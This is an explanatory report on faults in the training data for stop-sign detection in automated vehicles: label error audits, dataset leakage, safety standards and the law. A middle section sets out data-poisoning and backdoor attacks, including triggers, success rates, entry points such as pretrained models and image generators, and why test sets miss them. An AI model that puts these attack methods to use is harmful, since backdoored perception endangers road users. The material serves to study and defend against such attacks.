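| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
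| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

The two highest figures overstate the carelessness of the original annotators, because KITTI's makers deliberately left some regions unlabelled and COCO often has one label for a whole group of objects. Even so, missing boxes far outnumber wrong classes in all four datasets. Most of the objects without boxes are small or hard to identify, as distant and half-hidden stop signs are. A separate check by experts put the share of wrong classes in the original labels somewhat higher, between 1% and 4%. In a sample of images, the new labels still left out 12% of the visible objects in KITTI and 6% in COCO.

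COCO is the only one of the four datasets in which the team relabelled stop signs. In its 5,000 validation images, the number of stop-sign labels fell by almost a third, from 75 to 52, while traffic-light labels rose from 637 to 831. The drop in stop-sign labels is a net change that may combine removals and additions, so it is not an error rate. Penquitt and colleagues attribute changes of this kind mainly to ambiguous objects and inconsistent criteria.

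To learn how annotation errors arise inside companies, Saeeda and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe between October 2024 and April 2025. They sorted about 1,050 passages from the transcripts by topic, dropped topics that came up three times or fewer, and arrived at 18 types of error. Six concern completeness, such as missing rare cases and too many images of ordinary conditions. Five concern accuracy, including wrong classes and inaccurate bounding boxes. The other seven concern consistency, such as when annotators disagree or when instructions change on the way from the car maker to the annotators.

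Several of the 18 are causes of bad labels rather than bad labels themselves. The experts often mentioned the lack of a feedback loop, which means annotators don't learn of their mistakes in time to avoid repeating them. One objected to 140-page instructions, and others described annotators who did not know what the labels were for. The study counts how often people raised a problem, which may differ from how often it occurs, and gives no error rates.

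The share of stop signs left unlabelled or mislabelled in a manufacturer's own training data is the error rate that matters most here, and it remains unknown. Published audits mostly cover public datasets, and developers keep their own data closed. Kang and colleagues' internal dataset is a partial exception, but it is small and the study covers no signs. A developer's data may well be cleaner than Udacity's, because a company with cars on the road has more reason to pay for checks. The company may also rely more on automatic labels, which would concentrate the remaining errors.

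### Experiments with damaged labels

Researchers can measure the effect of label errors by damaging good labels on purpose and training a detector on the result. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) did this with the car labels in KITTI. With the original labels, the detector's average precision was 0.629. Removing a quarter of the boxes at random lowered it to 0.593, and removing half lowered it to 0.518. Shifting and resizing boxes at the same two rates lowered it slightly more, to 0.577 and 0.502. Combining several kinds of damage lowered it to 0.457 and then 0.317, about half the original.

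A detector that loses less than a fifth of its score when half its labels are missing tolerates missing labels well. *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) found even greater tolerance for missing labels on very small objects seen from the air. Missing or extra labels lowered the detector's score by less than 2 points at noise levels of up to 60%. Wrong classes and inaccurate boxes did much more harm, and 30% box noise cut the score nearly in half. These results may apply to distant stop signs, which are also tiny, but road scenes differ from aerial ones. Average precision also penalizes badly placed boxes, even though a car can still stop for a sign it has located only roughly.

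*Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) likewise found that wrong class labels did the most damage, followed by boxes around nothing and then missing boxes. Newer detectors tend to be less affected by all three errors, according to *Universal Noise Annotation* (2023).

An experiment on detecting people suggests where this tolerance ends. *Weakly Supervised Dataset Collection for Robust Person Detection* (2020) displaced a growing share of one million boxes. The detector missed 23.9% of people with undamaged boxes, 26.8% with 40% of the boxes displaced, 29.0% with 80% displaced and 38.6% with all of them displaced. Displacing the last fifth of the boxes raised the miss rate more than displacing the first four fifths, perhaps because the detector could still learn roughly what it should from a minority of correct boxes.

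The three experiments on cars, aerial objects and people did not test traffic signs, and they mostly damaged labels at random, which is the kind of error that does least harm. Removing 100 labels from 50,000 at random would have no visible effect on any of these scores. Removing 100 from foliage signs alone might not either, because an average over all stop signs would hide the extra misses. An experiment on the hazard itself would remove the labels from one variant and report that variant's miss rate separately.

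### Why a test may not reveal the fault

Developers usually divide one collection into training and test images, so the same people have labelled both under the same rules. Suppose the test set contains 50 stop signs behind foliage, and the annotators skipped 20 of them. A network that misses those 20 signs is not penalised, because they are not in the labels. A network that finds all 50 is marked as making 20 false detections. A developer who chooses between the two by test score will therefore pick the worse one.

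Penquitt and colleagues' results for KITTI show how much a detector's score can depend on the test labels. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 74.7 out of 100 when tested against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector with no special training on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its apparent false detections were real objects that the original labels left out. It outscored YOLOv8-L on the new labels, but much of the change in scores comes from regions that KITTI deliberately leaves unlabelled rather than from labelling mistakes. On the other three datasets, scores changed by less than 10 points and the ranking of detectors stayed largely the same.

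Dataset leakage, the overlap between training and test data, can hide a fault even when the labels are right. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) demonstrates this for networks that draw a map of lane lines, road edges and pedestrian crossings from the car's sensor data. Researchers usually train and test these networks on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose makers divided the recordings by time. The cars had driven the same streets repeatedly, so in nuScenes about 80% of the validation images and 85% of the test images were taken within 5 metres of a place in the training data.

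The researchers divided the same recordings by location instead, keeping the mix of districts, weather and times of day similar, and retrained the networks. On nuScenes, the best camera-only network's score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100. On Argoverse 2, which covers a larger area and had less overlap, the same method's score fell from 65.3 to 55.2. With the original division, one network had correctly drawn a side road that was not visible in any of its images, apparently because it recognised the place and reproduced a memorised map.

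A stop sign stays in one place, as a road edge does, so dividing recordings by time can put the same sign in both training and test data. The network could then learn to associate a particular building with a stop sign. This may well inflate test scores less for signs than for maps, since a network can read a visible sign without having memorized the place, but the study did not measure the effect for signs.

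Taking more images of the same places does not solve the problem. With four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives, one network's score rose by up to 24.9 points under the original division but by at most 0.7 points under the division by location. The number of images in a collection can therefore be a poor measure of its variety. If each approach to a sign yields 50 images, the 250 foliage images in the earlier example show only five signs. A random division of those images would almost certainly put all five signs in both the training set and the test set, and a network could pass the test by memorizing the five junctions.

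## Deliberate corruption of training data

An attacker who poisons training data deliberately adds the kinds of errors that annotators make by accident. This changes the model before the manufacturer builds the car, so every car that runs the model has the fault. Retraining on the same data will not remove it, because the corrupted images are still there. Putting stickers on a stop sign, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged, and the effect ends when a road crew cleans the sign.

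### Lowering accuracy or planting a backdoor

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks on vehicle vision and groups poisoning attacks by the errors they aim to cause. Some attacks raise the model's errors on every kind of image. Others affect a few chosen images or one subgroup, which could be the stop signs that road workers hold, and leave overall accuracy intact. A backdoor also leaves overall accuracy intact, because the model behaves normally until a chosen mark, the trigger, appears in the image. The model then gives the answer the attacker chose.

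Attacks on overall accuracy typically need access to more of the data than attacks that use a trigger. As in the foliage example, if a share *q* of the labels is wrong, training pushes the "stop" score towards 1 − *q*. To spoil the recognition of stop signs in general, an attacker would have to outweigh tens of thousands of correct labels. But if the trigger is a mark that appears only in the attacker's images, every example of it carries the attacker's label, so *q* is 1 and the best-fitting "stop" score for a marked stop sign is zero. The attacker then needs only enough examples for the network to learn to detect the mark.

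An attack on overall accuracy can require altering a lot of training data. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) added a faint pattern to each training image, with one pattern for each class of sign. The network learned the patterns, which clean images lack, instead of the signs. On a collection of German signs in 43 classes, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.90% to 10.6% with slightly visible patterns, and to 52.1% with barely visible ones.

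The attack worked only when the team poisoned all 31,367 training images. With 95% of them poisoned, accuracy stayed above 90%, apparently because the network could learn the signs from the remaining 1,600 or so clean images. The team reversed even the full attack by training on versions of the poisoned images with altered or inverted colours, which returned accuracy to 96.05%. A developer who tested the poisoned network on clean images would notice the failure immediately. But if the test images came from the same poisoned collection, they would carry the same patterns and the score would probably look excellent.

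### The stop-sign backdoor of 2017

The best-known backdoor experiment used stop signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a network, then checks the result on test images the company has never seen. They trained a detector on 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. To plant the backdoor, they added copies of stop-sign images with a picture pasted on the sign and the label changed to "speed limit". They tried three pictures, each about the size of a sticky note.

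| Trigger used in training | Unmarked stop signs read correctly | Unmarked speed limits read correctly | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 89.7% | 88.3% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The backdoored networks classified unmarked stop signs about as accurately as the clean one did. Average accuracy over all three classes never fell by more than three percentage points, so Gu and colleagues concluded that the networks would pass the customer's tests. But accuracy on speed limit signs fell by 12 points in the worst case. A customer who looked at each class separately might have been dissatisfied, although nothing in the figures would have pointed to a backdoor.

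In most of these tests, the team added the marks to the images digitally. The only physical evidence was a photograph of a stop sign near their office with a yellow sticky note on it, which the network classified as a speed limit sign with a score of 0.95. Unlike the stickers in Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, the note did not need a carefully computed pattern. The attacker can choose almost any mark, including one that looks innocent, because the network has learned to respond to it.

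The team then tested whether a backdoor survives when a developer downloads a trained network and adapts it to a new task. They kept the layers that extract visual features from a backdoored network trained on American signs, and retrained the final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The adapted network correctly classified 74.9% of unmarked Swedish signs but only 61.6% of marked ones. A network adapted from one without the backdoor correctly classified 72.7% of unmarked signs and 70.2% of marked ones.

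After retraining on clean data, the mark still lowered the network's accuracy. The experiment could not show whether marked stop signs would still be read as speed limits, because the Swedish signs were sorted into five broad classes, none of them reserved for stop signs. The team traced the effect to groups of units in the retained layers that responded only to the mark. Strengthening the influence of those units lowered accuracy on marked signs to 45.1%, which is 25 points below the untampered network and explains the 25% in the paper's abstract. It also lowered accuracy on unmarked signs to 68.3%, making the tampering easier to notice.

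### Why an ordinary test set misses a backdoor

A test score is an average over the test images, so it doesn't measure how the network responds to a trigger that none of them contains. A larger test set helps only if it happens to include the trigger. Testers can guess at accidental gaps in the training data and collect more pictures of signs in snow or behind leaves. A trigger is harder to guess because it can be any mark in any position, and only the attacker knows which.

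Some triggers occur by chance. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Al-Sarawi, Nepal and Abbott (2022) used natural objects as triggers for detectors and tested them on 19 real-world videos with about 11,800 frames. They concluded that a validation set alone could not reveal the backdoor. If the object appears next to one stop sign in 10,000, a test set with 300 stop signs has about a 3% chance of including an example. If the network already misses 30 of the 300 for ordinary reasons, testers are unlikely to notice that one more miss has a different cause.

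As with accidental label errors, test images taken from the same poisoned collection are misleading, because the test counts the backdoored network as correct when it reads a marked stop sign as a speed limit.

### Triggers on real signs and roads

Early backdoors in object detectors worked mainly on digital images and poorly under physical conditions, according to *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023). Researchers have since tried to design triggers that work outdoors. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a fluorescent ink mark that appears only under ultraviolet light, so an attacker could activate it from a distance. They built versions that hid a sign from the detector, made a blank sign look like a real one, or changed a sign's predicted class.

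The team took 104 phone photographs of marked signs from 5 metres away, with the lamp on. Each version succeeded in at least 94% of the photographs, against two detectors and two vision-language models. On unmarked signs, the detectors' average precision fell by only 0.14 percentage points. These results assume an attacker who controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model for download.

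Success dropped sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. The team measured this with the version that turned other signs into stop signs, and argued that the drop hardly matters because a car acts on a sign only when it is close enough to recognise it. That is reasonable for a false stop, but to make a car miss a stop sign, the trigger has to work before the car registers the sign. At 35 mph, even a hard stop takes about 25 metres. If the hiding version becomes unreliable at a similar distance, a car that reads the sign from farther away and remembers it would still stop.

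The sticky note in the 2017 experiment raises the same difficulty. It is about a tenth as wide as an American stop sign. In Lazar and colleagues' example, the sign is about 40 pixels wide in the camera image at 50 metres, so the note would be only about four pixels wide. The network might well classify the sign correctly before it could detect the trigger. None of these experiments followed a car through a whole approach, with tracking and braking, as Wang and colleagues did for altered signs.

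*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) found that its attack worked less often on real roads than in simulation. The researchers placed traffic cones as triggers on four closed roads and took 100 photographs by day and night. The attack succeeded in 57% of them. Digitally adding rain, blur or obstructions to the photographs lowered this to between 45% and 49%. The backdoored network had not trained on pictures from those roads, as would probably be the case in a real attack.

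### Poisoned image generators

Developers increasingly add computer-generated pictures to their training data, for instance when they have too few photographs of a rare sign. Many use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a realistic image in small steps. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who trains such a model to generate traffic signs and uploads it to a popular website. A developer downloads it and asks for pictures of various signs. Most are normal, but some of the pictures for one class contain a hidden trigger. The developer then poisons the training set by adding these pictures, even though the attacker never had access to it.

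Aiken and colleagues designed this scenario partly in response to earlier attacks on generators. They consider those attacks unrealistic because the attacker must control the noise the generator starts from, and an attacker has no such control on someone else's computer. In the new attack, the generator produces marked pictures from ordinary noise.

The team tested the attack on the German signs and on a new collection of American and Canadian signs in 40 classes. They trained classifiers on the generated pictures. Depending on the collection and the method of generating pictures, the classifiers assigned 79% to 99% of marked signs, whatever their true class, to the class the attacker had chosen. Accuracy on unmarked signs fell by at most about two percentage points.

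Very few of the pictures needed to carry the mark. For the American and Canadian signs, the generator put the mark in 15% to 18% of the pictures of one class. Each class had 1,000 pictures, so roughly 150 to 180 pictures were marked in a training set of 40,000, or less than 0.5%. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, a backdoor in a vision-language model exceeded 79% success only once more than 4% of the training examples were poisoned. The two experiments differ too much to give a general threshold, but they show that a training set can be unsafe even when a low share of its images are bad.

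In another version of the attack, every label was correct, so a reviewer checking the labels would find nothing wrong. The generator added the mark only to pictures of a single class, and the classifier learned to associate the mark with that class. The classifier then assigned between 18% and 64% of marked signs to that class.

The attack has limitations that the headline figures do not reflect. Aiken and colleagues also tried to make the classifiers mistake marked signs of one class, and no other, for a second class. The success rates looked high, but the mark affected other classes too, and the team concluded that this version does not yet work as intended. This lack of selectivity does not protect stop signs, because a mark that makes classifiers read every sign as a speed limit also makes them misread a stop sign. The team used a bright magenta square as the mark because it was easy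 to count automatically. All the tests were digital, and the classifiers trained entirely on generated pictures. A developer who mixed in real photographs would dilute the marked pictures.

### Points of entry

An attacker's options depend on whether they can change the images, the labels or the trained model. The table lists the main places where an outsider or insider could intervene.

| Entry point | What an attacker could control | What stands in the way |
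|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Images and labels that they contribute | The developer has to choose that dataset, and other data dilute it |
| Labelling contractor | Labels, but usually not the images | Second annotators and spot checks |
| Recordings uploaded by cars | What the cameras see, but rarely the labels | The company selects the recordings and receives a great many |
| Pretrained model | Everything about the model before the download | Later training may weaken a backdoor |
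| Image generator | Generated images, including ones that do not fit their labels | Real images dilute the generated ones |
| Developer's own storage or training system | Images, labels and the model itself | The attacker needs to be an insider or break in |

An annotator who cannot edit images, and so cannot paste a trigger onto them, could still mislabel every stop sign that already has some visible feature, such as a particular kind of graffiti. An audit of overall label accuracy could easily miss these errors because they are confined to signs with that feature. A second annotator who labels the same images independently would expose the pattern unless the two were working together.

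When a company trains on recordings uploaded from its cars, anyone can put a marked sign in front of a passing car, but the company chooses the label, and a correct label would teach the network to ignore the mark. End-to-end networks weaken this protection because they learn by imitating recorded drivers. A driver who repeatedly ran stop signs bearing a certain mark would supply both the image and the wrong answer. But the driver's recordings would have to get past the company's filters and would be a tiny part of the total.

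An attacker needs the least access to corrupt a system through a pretrained model, since they can publish one and wait for others to use it. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of such models, when it offered 39 of them. They pointed out that an attacker could edit its public wiki to link to a different file. Some of the models' pages gave a digital fingerprint for checking the download, but 22 had none. On one well-known model's page, the fingerprint did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments mentioned it. The mismatch was probably an oversight, but it suggests that few users were checking. These observations date from 2017, and the team expected security to improve.

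An audit of the developer's own images also won't find a backdoor in a downloaded model, because the poisoned images were in someone else's training set. The developer can have flawless data, correct labels and a complete record of every change, and still build a car that responds to the trigger.

### How realistic the threat is

The threat may be overstated, partly because many things have to go right for the attacker. Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical, remote and privileged access, and do not assume that one attacker has all three. A backdoor for stop signs usually requires two of them. The attacker first has to get corrupted data or a corrupted model into development, where it must survive selection and further training, perhaps for years. Someone then has to put the trigger on a sign where a car with that model will pass. Even then, the car may stop if the junction is on its map.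 A vandal can get much the same result without a backdoor by covering the sign with a bag.

The experiments also favor the attacker. Gu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues gave the attacker full control of training, and Aiken and colleagues let the generator supply all the training pictures. Each group attacked models they had trained themselves, not a manufacturer's. In the findings discussed earlier, regulators did not attribute any of the stopping failures to training data, let alone to tampering.

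That record is weak evidence of safety, though. A backdoor does nothing until the trigger appears, so a poisoned fleet could drive for years without showing a fault. After a crash, the attacker could remove the mark or switch off the lamp, and investigators would find a normal stop sign that the car had missed. They would need the training data and the model's history to identify the cause, and manufacturers rarely publish either.

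Poisoning also offers an attacker more than putting a bag over the sign does. A covered sign endangers every driver at one junction, and someone will soon report it. A small mark that triggers a poisoned model doesn't affect human drivers, and the same mark could work on any sign that cars using the model pass. If the poisoning targets a natural subgroup, such as road workers' signs, no one has to go to the roadside to mark them.

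A hidden backdoor would be hard to find, but that is not evidence that one exists. Penquitt and colleagues found that accidental label errors were common in every dataset they relabelled, whereas the backdoor studies show only that a backdoor is feasible. Accidental faults are therefore probably the more urgent problem for most developers. The likelihood of deliberate faults depends heavily on where a company gets its models and data. A company that downloads a pretrained network and a sign generator from strangers gives outsiders two ways to plant a backdoor without breaking into its systems. A company that trains from scratch on its own recordings, labelled by its own staff, removes both routes, but a dishonest employee could still plant one.

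## Turning the hazard into requirements on a dataset

Safety engineers deal with a hazard by writing requirements for a product and testing whether it meets them. They can do the same for training data, provided each requirement is specific enough that a dataset can fail it. For example, they can reject a dataset if more than 1% of the hand-held stop signs in its images lack a correct label. They can't test a dataset against the rule "include enough stop signs", because the rule doesn't define "enough". Several standards describe how to derive specific requirements from a hazard, but they leave the developer to choose the numbers.

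### What the main standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes three of the four main standards. ISO 26262, the source of the severity ratings used earlier, covers malfunctions. The 2018 edition is still current, although ISO began a 12-week vote on a new draft of Part 8 on 14 October 2026. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* states that the standard does not address "nominal performance", or how well a system performs when nothing in it has failed.

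A network that has faithfully learned from bad labels therefore falls under ISO 21448. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by an inadequate specification, such as one that leaves out hand-held signs, or by a component's inadequate performance, such as a detector's failure to find signs behind leaves. The scope includes remote staff whose answers can affect the car's decisions, as in the Austin school bus case. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so data poisoning falls under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. ISO started revising ISO 21448 in October 2025.

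ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals most directly with data. It extends both older standards to AI and has a clause on datasets. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members. The introduction explains that AI in cars is too varied, and changes too quickly, for ISO to give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptable. Each project has to build its own argument, so a developer should not expect to find a required number of stop-sign images. ISO also offers no specific guidance on software tools that themselves use AI, such as a network that draws the first version of the labels, though a later clause covers confidence in development tools generally.

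ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026, it registered projects for a vocabulary and a set of general requirements, two parts of the full standard due to replace the specification. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* describes the general requirements as independent of any particular AI technology, with more detailed parts on methods such as machine learning to follow. In June 2026, ISO began work on a supporting report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

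UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third edition, 2023), from the US standards body UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not apply to driver assistance. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. None of the four standards is binding on a company unless a law or contract requires the company to follow it.

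### The life cycle of a dataset

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset as something that engineers specify, build, check and maintain, much like a car part. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes how a team could apply this approach. All five authors work for Qualcomm, which sells chips and driving software to car makers and so has a commercial interest in a method that lets suppliers show their data are sound.

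Suppose a company wants its robotaxis to obey the stop signs that road workers hold. It first derives the dataset's requirements from what the perception system has to do and from the operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which the cars will drive. If the cars will pass roadworks at night, the dataset needs images of hand-held signs at night. During design, the team decides whether to record, stage or simulate these scenes, and which details to store with each image, such as the weather and location. During implementation, the team records or generates the images and labels them.

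Verification checks the dataset against the written requirements, while validation checks whether it is fit for its intended use. A dataset might contain the required number of hand-held signs and still fail validation because the worker faces the camera squarely in every image, whereas workers on real roads turn and lower their signs. The dataset needs maintenance for as long as cars use the network trained on it, because signs, roads and labelling rules change.

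Engineers draw these stages as a V, with requirements and design on the left and the matching checks on the right. They link each dataset requirement to the system requirement behind it and to the test that checks it. If a state introduces a new design for hand-held signs, the links show which requirements, images and tests the team has to revisit. After retraining, the team also has to repeat the tests for other signs. Abbaspour and colleagues cite the principle that changing anything changes everything, since retraining on new images can change how a network responds to signs that are not in those images.

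ISO/PAS 8800 also names nine properties from which a team can derive requirements. The explanations below follow Abbaspour and colleagues' working definitions, and the examples show how a stop-sign dataset could lack each property.

| Property | What it means | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labels are right to within a stated error | Boxes on distant stop signs are three pixels off |
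| Completeness | Every required kind of image and detail is present | The cars drive at night, but no image shows a stop sign at night |
| Correctness | The data are true to the real world | Simulated stop signs reflect headlights as no real sign does |
| Independence | Training and test data share no information that would inflate the score | Images of one approach are in both sets |
| Integrity | Nothing has corrupted the data | A file conversion deletes 1,000 stop-sign boxes |
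| Representativeness | The mix of images matches the intended roads | Most signs are in sunny suburbs, but the cars will work in a rainy city |
| Temporality | The data are recent enough | The images predate a new school bus sign |
| Traceability | People can reconstruct the data's origin and use | Nobody knows which networks learned from a mislabelled batch |
| Verifiability | Someone can check each claim objectively | The requirement is for "enough" signs behind foliage |

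"Integrity" here is close to the narrow sense, but it also covers accidental damage. A label that was wrong from the start is a fault of accuracy.

Published datasets document some of these properties much better than others. Abbaspour and colleagues looked for evidence of each property in nine datasets, simulators, tools and studies. For KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, they found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. None of the three descriptions included a quantified audit of the labels. Only the study of map-drawing networks that exposed the overlap in nuScenes had explicit evidence of independence. These ratings measure documentation rather than quality, so KITTI's "partial" for accuracy doesn't show how many boxes are missing. Penquitt and colleagues had to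 relabel the images to find that out.

### Four ways to look for hazards in a dataset

A team that only checks its requirements will miss any hazard it forgot to write a requirement for. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore recommends a safety analysis during the requirements, design and implementation stages. Abbaspour and colleagues discuss four methods, all of which predate today's neural networks.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, applies a list of guidewords to each part of a plan. For example, applying "no" to "images at night" prompts the team to ask what happens if there are none. The method is good at finding gaps early, but it takes a lot of work and its results depend on which experts take part.

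Fault tree analysis works backwards from one bad outcome. If the outcome is "the car misses a hand-held stop sign", the branches might be "the sign was hidden", "the training images contained no such signs" and "annotators labelled them as background". The team then looks for the causes of each branch, such as a class list with no entry for hand-held signs. The team can assign probabilities to the branches, but it has to know the bad outcome in advance.

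In failure mode and effects analysis, the team takes each step of the labelling process, lists how it could go wrong and traces how each failure would affect the car. This finds specific faults and helps to rank them, but it can overlook harm that arises only when two faults combine.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats development and driving as a system of people and machines that issue instructions to one another, and looks for unsafe instructions. For example, a manager might approve a new network for release although the test images no longer resemble the roads where the cars drive. This can happen even if every label is correct. STPA tends to generate more scenarios than a team can easily rank.

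### Tests that a dataset can fail

Abbaspour and colleagues give several example requirements that a dataset either meets or fails. One specifies at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated, for training and validating a network that assigns a class to every pixel. A dataset of 9,000 images fails, and so does one of 11,000 if people have annotated only 9,500 of them. This check is useful for a sign detector's training set because the 1,500 unannotated images could teach the network that the stop signs in them are background.

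A second requirement covers annotated examples of partly hidden pedestrians and allows no more than 70% of each pedestrian to be out of view. The test uses values on either side of the limit, so 69.9% passes and 70.1% fails. An example at exactly 70% also fails if the annotator measured it incorrectly. The framework relies on experts to guess likely errors that no written requirement anticipates, such as the network mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, and to add real or simulated images of such cases to the test set.

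Counting the images shows that the dataset meets the requirement, but not that 10,000 images are enough. Abbaspour and colleagues write that reviewers make sure the number is statistically adequate for the intended driving conditions, but give no calculation. A dataset with 50 images from each of only 200 approaches to stop signs would pass. So would 10,000 images with every stop sign labelled "speed limit", because the test checks that annotations exist, not that they are correct. A dataset of 9,000 correctly labelled images from 9,000 different junctions would fail.

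The limit on hidden pedestrians has a similar gap, since a dataset with every pedestrian in full view would meet it. The case study also did not include training a network, so it provides no evidence for the claim that catching the 1,500 images prevents a less capable network, though the claim is plausible.

### From a crash to a label audit

A requirement is easier to defend if the developer can trace it to a crash. The following chain does this for stop signs, and its numbers are illustrative.

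The hazard is that a driverless car misses a stop sign and collides with crossing traffic. Suppose the company sets a limit of one such crash in 200 million approaches, or about one every two years for a fleet that makes two million approaches a week. With the invented rates used earlier for maps, traffic and evasion, one miss in 2,000 ends in a crash. The cars can then miss the sign on at most one approach in 100,000, or ten in a million. The company divides those ten among the kinds of sign and conditions that its cars will meet.

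| Sign and conditions | Approaches per million | Misses allowed per million | Limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sign, clear view, dry daylight | 800,000 | 2 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Fixed sign, clear view, night or rain | 194,000 | 3 | 1 in 65,000 |
| Fixed sign partly behind foliage | 5,000 | 4.8 | 1 in 1,040 |
| Hand-held sign at roadworks | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 5,000 |

Hand-held signs have a small allowance because they are not on any map, so a car that misses one cannot use a map to correct the error. In this example, such a miss is 20 times as likely to end in a crash as the average miss. An overall limit alone would not protect road workers, because a car could miss one in 100 hand-held signs and still meet the limit if it missed no other signs.

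The company next decides what the dataset must contain. For hand-held signs, it might require images from 2,000 roadworks, including at least 300 at night, 300 in rain and 300 with the sign tilted or partly turned away. It counts roadworks rather than images, and it keeps all images of a site in the same set, either training or test.

The company also needs a limit on label errors. By the earlier formula for missing labels, if a car reports a stop sign only at scores above 0.7, the unlabelled share must stay below 30% in every group of signs that look alike to the network. The company sets a limit of 1% for each row of the table, which leaves a wide margin if errors are scattered. But with one sign at each of the 2,000 roadworks, 1% is 20 signs, and those might be all the signs that workers held edge-on to the camera. The limit therefore also has to apply to subgroups such as tilted signs.

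Test labels have to be more accurate than training labels, because the test can't count a miss on a sign the annotators overlooked. To confirm a miss rate of one in 5,000, the company needs test labels with an error rate below that. Human annotators are unlikely to reach that accuracy from the images alone, so the company needs another record of where the signs were, such as the log of a staged test.

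The chain ends with two tests:

- **Training labels.** An auditor picks 300 hand-held signs at random and checks their labels. The dataset passes if all 300 are correct, because with an error rate of 1% or more the chance of finding no errors would be below 5%. The auditor has to pick from a record of signs that were really there, since a sample of existing labels can't include the missing ones.
- **Trained network.** The car makes 15,000 separate approaches to hand-held signs. It passes if it registers every sign at least 49 metres before the line, the distance for a gentle stop from 35 mph. With a miss rate of one in 5,000 or more, the chance of such a perfect result would also be below 5%.

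The fleet in this example would pass 15,000 hand-held signs in seven or eight weeks, but a small company would have to stage most of them.

One link in the chain is weak, because no known formula shows that images from 2,000 roadworks with 1% label error will produce a miss rate of one in 5,000. The company has to choose the dataset figures by judgement, train a network, measure the result and tighten the requirements if the network fails. Because a dataset can meet every requirement on its contents and still be insufficient, the chain cannot end with the label audit.

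Applying the HAZOP guidewords to the chain exposes other ways in which it could fail.

| Part of the chain | "No" | "Less" | "Wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on misses | No separate limit for signs that are not on the map | The limit covers only daytime driving | The limit applies to single images instead of whole approaches |
| Images | No hand-held signs | 2,000 images from 40 approaches | Signs of a design that the local authority does not use |
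| Labels | Annotators leave hand-held signs as background | Annotators label only the signs close to the camera | Annotators choose "other sign" |
| Test | No miss rate for each kind of sign | Too few approaches to detect one miss in 5,000 | The roadworks are the same as in training |

Some of these entries call for a new requirement. If annotators label only nearby signs, the labels could pass the audit for close signs, and the network could still recognise a hand-held sign too late for the car to brake. The team could require labels on every sign at least ten pixels wide, for example.

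The guidewords are less useful against deliberate faults. The guideword "wrong" may prompt a team to look for mislabelled signs, but it does not reveal which small mark an attacker has chosen as a trigger. Abbaspour and colleagues leave protection against tampering to future research. Evidence that the data has not been tampered with would have to come from tools that check labels, compare images and record changes.

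### What the law requires

As of late 2026, EU, UK and US federal law set no maximum label error or minimum number of stop signs for a car's training data. Of the main laws, only the EU's AI Act has an article devoted to training data. Article 10 requires the data behind a high-risk AI system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. A dataset without hand-held stop signs would probably not meet this requirement if the cars had to drive through roadworks.

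However, Article 10 does not apply directly to the software in an ordinary car. Before car makers can sell a model in the EU, they need type approval, an official confirmation that it meets the technical rules. The AI Act exempts vehicles under this system from almost all its requirements for high-risk AI, but requires the European Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes future type-approval rules for AI safety components. Until the Commission does so, car makers can use Article 10 as a model but do not have to follow it.

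Existing EU rules on automated driving concentrate on the vehicle's behaviour and its maker's safety management. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country where it drives. Authorities audit the manufacturer's processes and test the vehicle. A car that ran stop signs would break these rules whatever its training data contained, but a short series of tests might not include the kind of sign the car misses.

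EU law requires sign recognition to be tested for speed limits. Since July 2024, every new car has needed intelligent speed assistance, and approval of the system includes a road test of how reliably it determines the limit. This requirement, too, applies to the system's performance rather than its training data.

UN regulations, which the EU and many other countries apply, add little on stop signs. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Stop signs should be rare on such roads. National experts completed a draft of a much broader UN regulation on automated driving in January 2026, but they did not expect it to take effect before 2027.

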